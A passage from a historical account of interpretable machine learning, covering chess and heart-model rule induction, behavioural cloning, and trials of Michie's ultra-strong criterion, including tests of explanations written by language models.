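| FOIL | "adjacent" and "less than" | 1,000 | 99.7% |
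| LINUS with a tree learner | "adjacent", "less than" and "equal" | 100 | 98.1% |
| LINUS with a tree learner | "adjacent", "less than" and "equal" | 1,000 | 99.7% |

Given only coordinates, Cigol did best, using far fewer examples than XpertRule. Its most accurate program, at 91.4%, had separate clauses for the rook and black king sharing a file, the rook and black king sharing a rank, and both kings occupying one square. It had no general rule that neighbouring kings are illegal and listed five cases instead. Duce did worse than always answering "legal". The Turing Institute group had prepared versions of Cigol and Duce that accepted every proposal automatically, which may explain much of Duce's failure, given what had happened in the neuropsychology trial.

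Michie and Bain then showed how much the trees' accuracy depended on the attributes. When they gave XpertRule the difference between every pair of coordinates, its accuracy rose from 69% to 97% or more. The trees used only six of the 15 differences, those comparing one piece's file or rank with another's. Cigol had therefore outperformed the trees largely because their original attributes were poor.

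The trees were still hard to read, with 41 and 49 nodes. The simplest rule that Michie and Bain could extract from one of them required a difference to be at least −0.5 and less than 0.5, which means that the rook and the black king are on the same rank. LINUS avoided this problem by turning relations into attributes, passing them to an ordinary tree learner and translating the answer back into logic. From 100 examples it produced six short clauses that were 98.5% accurate and easy to put into words. Logic made the result easier to read, but much of the accuracy came from relations that people had supplied. None of these studies tested whether reading the clauses made anyone better at the task. Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues later investigated that question in human trials.

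### Bratko's model of the heart

The chess examples came from endgame tables, which were computed from the complete rules of the game. Medicine has no such set of rules, so for KARDIO, the subject of a 1989 book, Bratko and his Ljubljana colleagues Igor Mozetič and Nada Lavrač wrote a model of the heart that could generate examples.

The model is qualitative, so it describes the heart's electrical activity with values such as "slow", "normal" and "fast" and does not calculate voltages. A doctor can follow it because it names the places where impulses begin and the paths they travel. To study an arrhythmia, or disturbed heart rhythm, the program puts one or more parts of the model into a faulty state and works out which patterns could appear on an electrocardiogram (ECG), a trace of this electrical activity. Repeating this for the possible combinations of faults gives a large table that links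 arrhythmias to ECG patterns. Induction then compresses the table into rules short enough for people to read.

The researchers also applied induction to the heart model itself. According to Lavrač and colleagues, an early form of the algorithm behind LINUS learned how the model's individual components behave.

The plan resembles the one used with ID3 in chess, which was to compute every case and then compress the results. But a chess table is correct if the program that built it is correct, while a table from KARDIO can only be as accurate as the model of the heart behind it, and compressing the table will not reveal the model's mistakes. Bratko and Michie published a paper in 1987 on this kind of "knowledge synthesis", using the chess ending with two bishops against a knight. They were evidently developing the approach together, and it is hard to say how much of KARDIO came from either man.

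### Learning from skilled performers

Some experts can demonstrate a skill but cannot explain it or break it down into concepts. Behavioural cloning records such a person at work and learns to choose the same action in the same situation. By 1969, Michie and Roger Chambers had tried this with Michie's BOXES program and a person balancing a pole on a cart. They found that the program could outperform its teacher. A person sometimes makes a wrong move in a familiar situation, but the program always makes the move favoured by the person's record, so occasional errors average out. Later researchers called this the "clean-up effect".

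Sammut, Michie and two colleagues applied the idea to a flight simulator in *Learning to Fly* (1992). They recorded human pilots' control actions and the aircraft's state at the time, and divided the flights into stages. They learned a separate decision tree for each control in each stage, because pilots use the elevators differently when climbing and when landing. The stages served the same purpose as Shapiro's subproblems in chess, and people again supplied them.

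Tanja Urbančič and Bratko reviewed the results in 1994, along with work on pole balancing, telephone-line scheduling and their own crane simulator. Michie reports that they found successful clones and the clean-up effect in all four tasks. The best clones came from a single person's records. Mixing several people's records made the clones worse, presumably because a compromise between two good styles may not itself be good.

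They also found two serious weaknesses. First, the method did not reliably produce a successful clone, and a clone that worked could fail after a small change in the task. Second, the trees gave only limited insight into the skill and did not show what the person was trying to achieve or how one thing caused another.

A later pole-balancing program shows how the two weaknesses are connected. The main way to score was to drive the cart back and forth across the middle of the track as often as possible without dropping the pole. A tree learned from an expert's recordings balanced the pole more steadily than the expert did, but it kept the cart near the middle and seldom crossed it. Nothing in the recordings identified crossing the middle as the goal, and the tree had smoothed out the small errors that helped carry the expert's cart across.

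In the 1980s, A. Makarovic worked out a readable rule for a related task, balancing two poles, one on top of the other. The rule checks six quantities in a fixed order, beginning with how fast the lower pole is turning, and pushes left or right according to the first one that is too large. A person can learn it in a few minutes, but Makarovic derived it by hand from the equations of motion and found the work almost prohibitively laborious. BOXES learned the same task by trial and error, without equations, but produced a table of 486 separate settings.

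By 1995 Michie thought that clones needed explicit goals. Other groups had already built more robust simulated pilots by writing the goals in by hand. Sammut and Bratko's group then looked for ways to learn the goals from the recordings, so that a program would first infer what the person was aiming for and then learn how to achieve it. A trainee can also use a goal such as "reach this height before turning", unlike a long list of stick positions. Most behavioural cloning now uses neural networks, which can learn from much richer recordings, such as video, but do not represent goals in a readable form either.

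## Do people learn from what the machine learned? Michie's criterion and its tests (1988 to 2026)

By the late 1980s Michie's circle had produced plenty of readable rules, but nobody had measured whether reading them made people better at anything. In 1988, in a conference paper called *Machine learning in the next five years*, Michie set out three criteria that a learning program might meet:

- **Weak:** it predicts better as it receives more data.
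- **Strong:** it also states what it has learned in symbolic form.
- **Ultra-strong:** it also teaches the result to people, who then do the task better than they would after studying the training data alone.

MENACE meets only the weak criterion. Quinlan's chess trees meet the strong criterion because they are symbolic. How opaque they are does not matter, because only the ultra-strong criterion depends on the reader.

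Almost thirty years passed before anyone tested Michie's criterion. In *Ultra-strong machine learning* (2018), Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues said they knew of no earlier attempt, even among ILP researchers. They attributed the delay to the difficulty of measuring comprehensibility. Michie had judged learning programs on both accuracy and comprehensibility, but definitions from the 1990s, such as Mitchell's, kept only accuracy because it was easy to measure. They thought this ultimately favoured statistical methods over symbolic ones. Their account is plausible, but they had a stake in symbolic methods, and statistical methods also gained users because they were more accurate.

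### A reading test for programs

Muggleton and colleagues based their measure of comprehensibility on school comprehension tests, in which children read a passage and answer questions about it. The comprehensibility of a program *P* for a population *S*, written *C*(*S*, *P*), is the mean accuracy with which people from *S* can use *P* to classify new cases, after studying it briefly and without seeing it again. The new cases are a random sample of those the program covers.

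To test Michie's criterion, researchers compare two such scores. *C*(*S*, *E*) is people's accuracy after they study only the training examples *E*. *C*(*S*, *M*(*E*)) is their accuracy after they study the program that learning method *M* derived from those examples. The method is ultra-strong for that population and task if

*C*(*S*, *M*(*E*)) > *C*(*S*, *E*)

Comprehensibility therefore depends on a program's readers as well as the program. The same clauses might be clear to Prolog programmers and useless to everyone else.

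Argument-based machine learning, which Bratko and two colleagues described in 2007, is built around explanations that experts attach to selected training examples. With Quinlan's weather data, an expert might add that one rainy morning was unsuitable because it was windy, and the program would use that reason in forming its rules. Muggleton and colleagues object that the method does not meet the ultra-strong criterion, because nothing guarantees that users will understand the resulting rules. Rules that follow an expert's own reasons may well be easier to understand, but this still has to be tested with users.

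### Family trees and imaginary chemistry

In April 2016, cognitive science students at the University of Osnabrück read short Prolog programs about a family tree. The researchers analysed answers from 78 of the 87 participants, excluding those who did not finish or mostly answered "don't know". Each program defined one relation, such as grandparent, but the relation was named only *p*. Students answered seven questions about who stood in that relation to whom and suggested a name for it.

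Some students saw the familiar words "father" and "mother" in the programs, while others saw meaningless labels. In half the problems, the program also contained an extra relation that meant "parent" but had no helpful name, much like a relation produced by predicate invention. The extra relation shortened the great-grandparent program from eight clauses to three.

Students who named a relation correctly also scored higher on the questions:

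| Relation | Mean score out of 7, correct name | Mean score out of 7, wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 6.68 (28 students) | 5.15 (46 students) |
| Grandparent | 6.56 (50 students) | 5.04 (23 students) |
| Great-grandparent | 6.76 (54 students) | 5.78 (18 students) |
| Ancestor | 5.75 (32 students) | 3.08 (39 students) |

Asking students to name the relation before they answered the questions did not generally raise their scores, so it is more likely that understanding a program let students both name it and use it than that naming it produced understanding. The ancestor program, whose definition refers to itself, was the hardest, but every student saw it last, and some may have been tired.

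The extra relation helped less than ILP researchers might have hoped. The clearest benefit was for great-grandparent, among students who had meaningless labels and did the naming afterwards, and even that was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). Muggleton's programs had long selected for hypotheses that compress the data, but a shorter program is evidently not always easier to use.

The second trial, in December 2016, tested the ultra-strong criterion itself. Its 43 students, also from Osnabrück, imagined working in a chemical laboratory. They saw a list of substances linked by two kinds of reaction, with some pairs labelled "exothermic" or "not exothermic". The hidden rule was that a pair is exothermic if two reactions in a row lead from the first substance to the second. This rule has the same logical structure as the grandparent relation. Metagol, an ILP program, learned it as four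 clauses, one for each possible sequence of two reactions.

One group of 22 students first tried to find the rule without help. Thirteen wrote down an answer, and one was right. The researchers left that student out of the scores. The other 21 averaged 1.76 out of 7 on a test of new cases, then saw Metagol's clauses and averaged 5.24 on an equivalent test. A second group of 21 saw the clauses without trying to find the rule first and averaged 4.33. The difference between 4.33 and 5.24 was not significant, so practice on the first test probably does not explain most of the gain. Leaving out the successful student does not explain it either, because that student's full marks would have raised the unaided average only to 2.0.

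Muggleton and colleagues call this the first demonstration of ultra-strong machine learning. The improvement is large, but the trial was small and the unaided score was easy to beat. Guessing on the five true-or-false questions alone would earn 2.5 points on average, so an unaided score of 1.76 suggests that many students chose "don't know". Part of the gain may have come from students becoming more willing to answer. All the students already knew Prolog, and the one concept they had to learn fits into a single English sentence, but no group received that sentence or any explanation other than the logic program. The trial shows that a correct rule helped these students, but not that a logic program was the best way to present it.

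### When explanations do harm

In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2020), Ai, Muggleton and colleagues turned learned rules into English text and pictures for people who could not read Prolog. They began with noughts and crosses, the game MENACE had played, and tested the explanations on London undergraduates, German schoolchildren and online workers. They found no consistent effect. Many of the adults already played too well to improve much, and the amount of information overwhelmed the children.

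They then disguised noughts and crosses as the Island Game, in which players take turns claiming nine territories on three islands and win by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. The winning combinations match the lines in noughts and crosses, but few people would notice.

An ILP program called MIPlain learned how to win in one, two or three moves. Its rules rely on the idea of a "pair", which is two of a player's marks in a line whose third square is free:

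- To win in one move, complete a line.
- To win in two, make a move that gives you two pairs and leaves your opponent with none, because your opponent can block only one of them.
- To win in three, make one pair, and after your opponent blocks it, use the two-move rule.

Everyone answered 15 questions, trained on nine positions with the correct moves shown, and then answered 15 more. One group also saw explanations of why the right moves worked and the wrong ones did not. The main analysis covered 58 online workers with middling initial scores, 29 in each group. The explanations made no difference to performance on one-move wins, improved it on two-move wins (p = 0.028) and worsened it on three-move wins (p = 0.005). A similar trial with students left only nine people to analyse, too few to support a conclusion.

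MIPlain's rules were correct at all three levels, so a correct rule in plain English can still make people worse at a task. Ai and colleagues explain this with a "cognitive window", which has two limits. The first concerns learning. They assume that people learn by searching through possible rules, and that a given group can take in at most *n* clauses. The number of programs of that size is

*B* = *mⁿp*⁽¹⁺ʲ⁾ⁿ

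where *m* is the number of permitted clause patterns, *p* the number of basic relations and *j* the most conditions a clause can have. In the Island Game these are 4, 2 and 2. From participants' written descriptions of their strategies, the researchers put *n* at two for the online workers and four for the students, which gives 1,024 and about a million possible programs. The three-move rule has seven clauses when written out in full, and the same formula then gives about 34 billion. People who meet a rule beyond their limit may learn only part of it and play worse as a result.

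The second limit is that an explanation will not help unless following it takes less mental effort than working from the basic rules of the game. Ai and colleagues estimate effort by counting the symbols a person has to keep in mind at each step. A board, for example, counts as ten symbols, one for the board and one for each square. The one-move rule does not meet this condition, because a player would look for a move that completes a line anyway.

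These limits closely resemble the two edges of Michie's human window, too much memory and too much calculation. Ai and colleagues draw on cognitive psychology and do not mention the human window, but one of them is Muggleton, Michie's former student, so the idea probably influenced them. They go further than Michie by quantifying the limits and predicting when an explanation will do harm. However, they estimated the learning limit from the same experiments it is supposed to explain. To test it properly, researchers would need to fix the limit in advance and then try a new task.

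### Teaching one step at a time

A teacher can divide a rule that is too large to learn at once. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022), in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, tried this with merge sort, a standard computer method for sorting a list. Given 4, 6, 5, 2, 3, 1, the method first merges neighbours into the ordered pairs 4–6, 2–5 and 1–3. It merges the first two pairs into 2–4–5–6, then merges that with 1–3 to finish. Each merge only requires repeatedly comparing the smallest items left in the two groups.

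A version of Metagol learned both merging and sorting. After learning to merge, it needed three clauses to describe sorting instead of five. Ai and colleagues expected people to benefit in the same way. They recruited 124 people without a programming background to arrange fruit by weight with a balance scale, and analysed the results of 79. The four groups differed in whether they learned merging or sorting first, and in whether they saw explanations based on Metagol's rules.

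People sorted better if they had learned to merge first. Some rediscovered the idea of dividing a list into parts and combining them, which the lessons on merging had not taught. Those who had also seen the explanations adapted their strategies and performed better still. The groups averaged about 20 people, so the findings need repeating. The benefit of learning in a good order would presumably be the same if a person had written the rules. Still, the findings give some support to Shapiro's hope that people could learn from rules divided into small named problems.

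### Explanations written by language models

In the game and sorting trials, researchers prepared by hand the templates that turned logic into English. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, used large language models instead. The task was to find the one faulty gate in an electrical circuit with as few tests as possible. Each test divides the suspect gates into two groups and shows which contains the fault. The best test divides them most evenly, because that provides the most information, measured by the entropy of the split, as in ID3. With eight suspect gates, an even split provides 1 bit, while a split of one and seven provides 0.54.

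An ILP program called Hopper learned this strategy in five stages, each building on the last. Two language models trained on computer code then described the learned programs in English, and a more general model, either DeepSeek R1 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, combined the descriptions into an explanation for non-specialists. Three models acting as judges rated explanations produced this way above the hand-made templates from the game and sorting trials.

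The judges' scores were a poor guide to correctness. One explanation described a method that fails on circuits in general, but the three models scored it 8, 6 and 9. Ai and colleagues therefore checked the highest-scoring explanations themselves before choosing which to use. The scoring criteria also included depth and level of detail, which may have favoured long answers over answers that people could easily learn from.

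For the first trial, they recruited 100 people online and analysed results from 83, of whom 58 saw the explanations and 25 did not. Everyone trained on circuits with feedback, then chose tests in three settings: circuits, blocked water pipes, and a search for a number in an ordered list. An even split is the best choice in all three. The explanations had no significant effect in any setting (p = 0.13, 0.47 and 0.15). Participants did much better than random choice, so the training and feedback may already have taught them most of what they needed.

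A revised version of the paper covers 144 people and adds a group who read short explanations written by experts. Forty people studied alone, 62 read the language models' prose and 42 read the experts' text. The main comparison, registered in advance, again showed no effect. The experts' text seemed to help the people who had started out stronger, but this analysis was exploratory. Comparing enough subgroups will often produce a difference by chance, so a new trial would have to confirm the result.

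Ai and colleagues suggest that the task was too easy or that the explanations demanded too much effort, which would fit the cognitive window. The explanations were long. One, on choosing the best test, introduces four named strategies and then a five-step procedure. The researchers' reference answer for the judges takes three sentences to explain the method, which is to compare the two groups each test would produce and choose the test whose smaller group is largest.

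At least one explanation may also have been misleading. For the task of dividing the gates, the reference answer groups the gates whose outgoing cables all lead to the test point. The explanation that participants read instead groups the gates that get all their power from the test point, which lie on the other side of it. So the trial does not settle whether language models can teach what an ILP program has learned. It used models from early 2025, and later ones might write shorter and more accurate explanations.

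### A standard for AI scientists

In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), Ross King adopts the ultra-strong criterion for machines that form hypotheses, carry out experiments and revise their conclusions. He argues that such a machine should be able to teach its discoveries to human scientists so that they can make predictions, design experiments or solve problems that were previously beyond them. He wants controlled studies of human performance to test this, because a language model can write a persuasive explanation that has little to do with how it reached its conclusion. He cites the 2018 chemistry trial, the most favourable result so far, as evidence that the criterion can be met.

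King's robot scientist, Adam, studied yeast genes. It represented rival hypotheses in logic, chose experiments to distinguish them, ran the experiments with laboratory robots and updated the probability of each hypothesis. King describes Adam as the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge on its own.

The University of Cambridge's *Ross King* profile lists him as a Fellow of the Alan Turing Institute in London, a different organisation from Michie's Turing Institute in Glasgow. King's clearer connection to Michie's circle is through Muggleton, who co-authored the 2004 paper on the robot scientist. King had already used ILP in drug research in 1992.

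King's standard is harder to meet than any test in the trials since 2016. In each trial, the researchers already knew the right answer, so they could check the explanation before showing it to anyone. With a new discovery, scientists would have to work out whether the machine was right while they were still learning from it.
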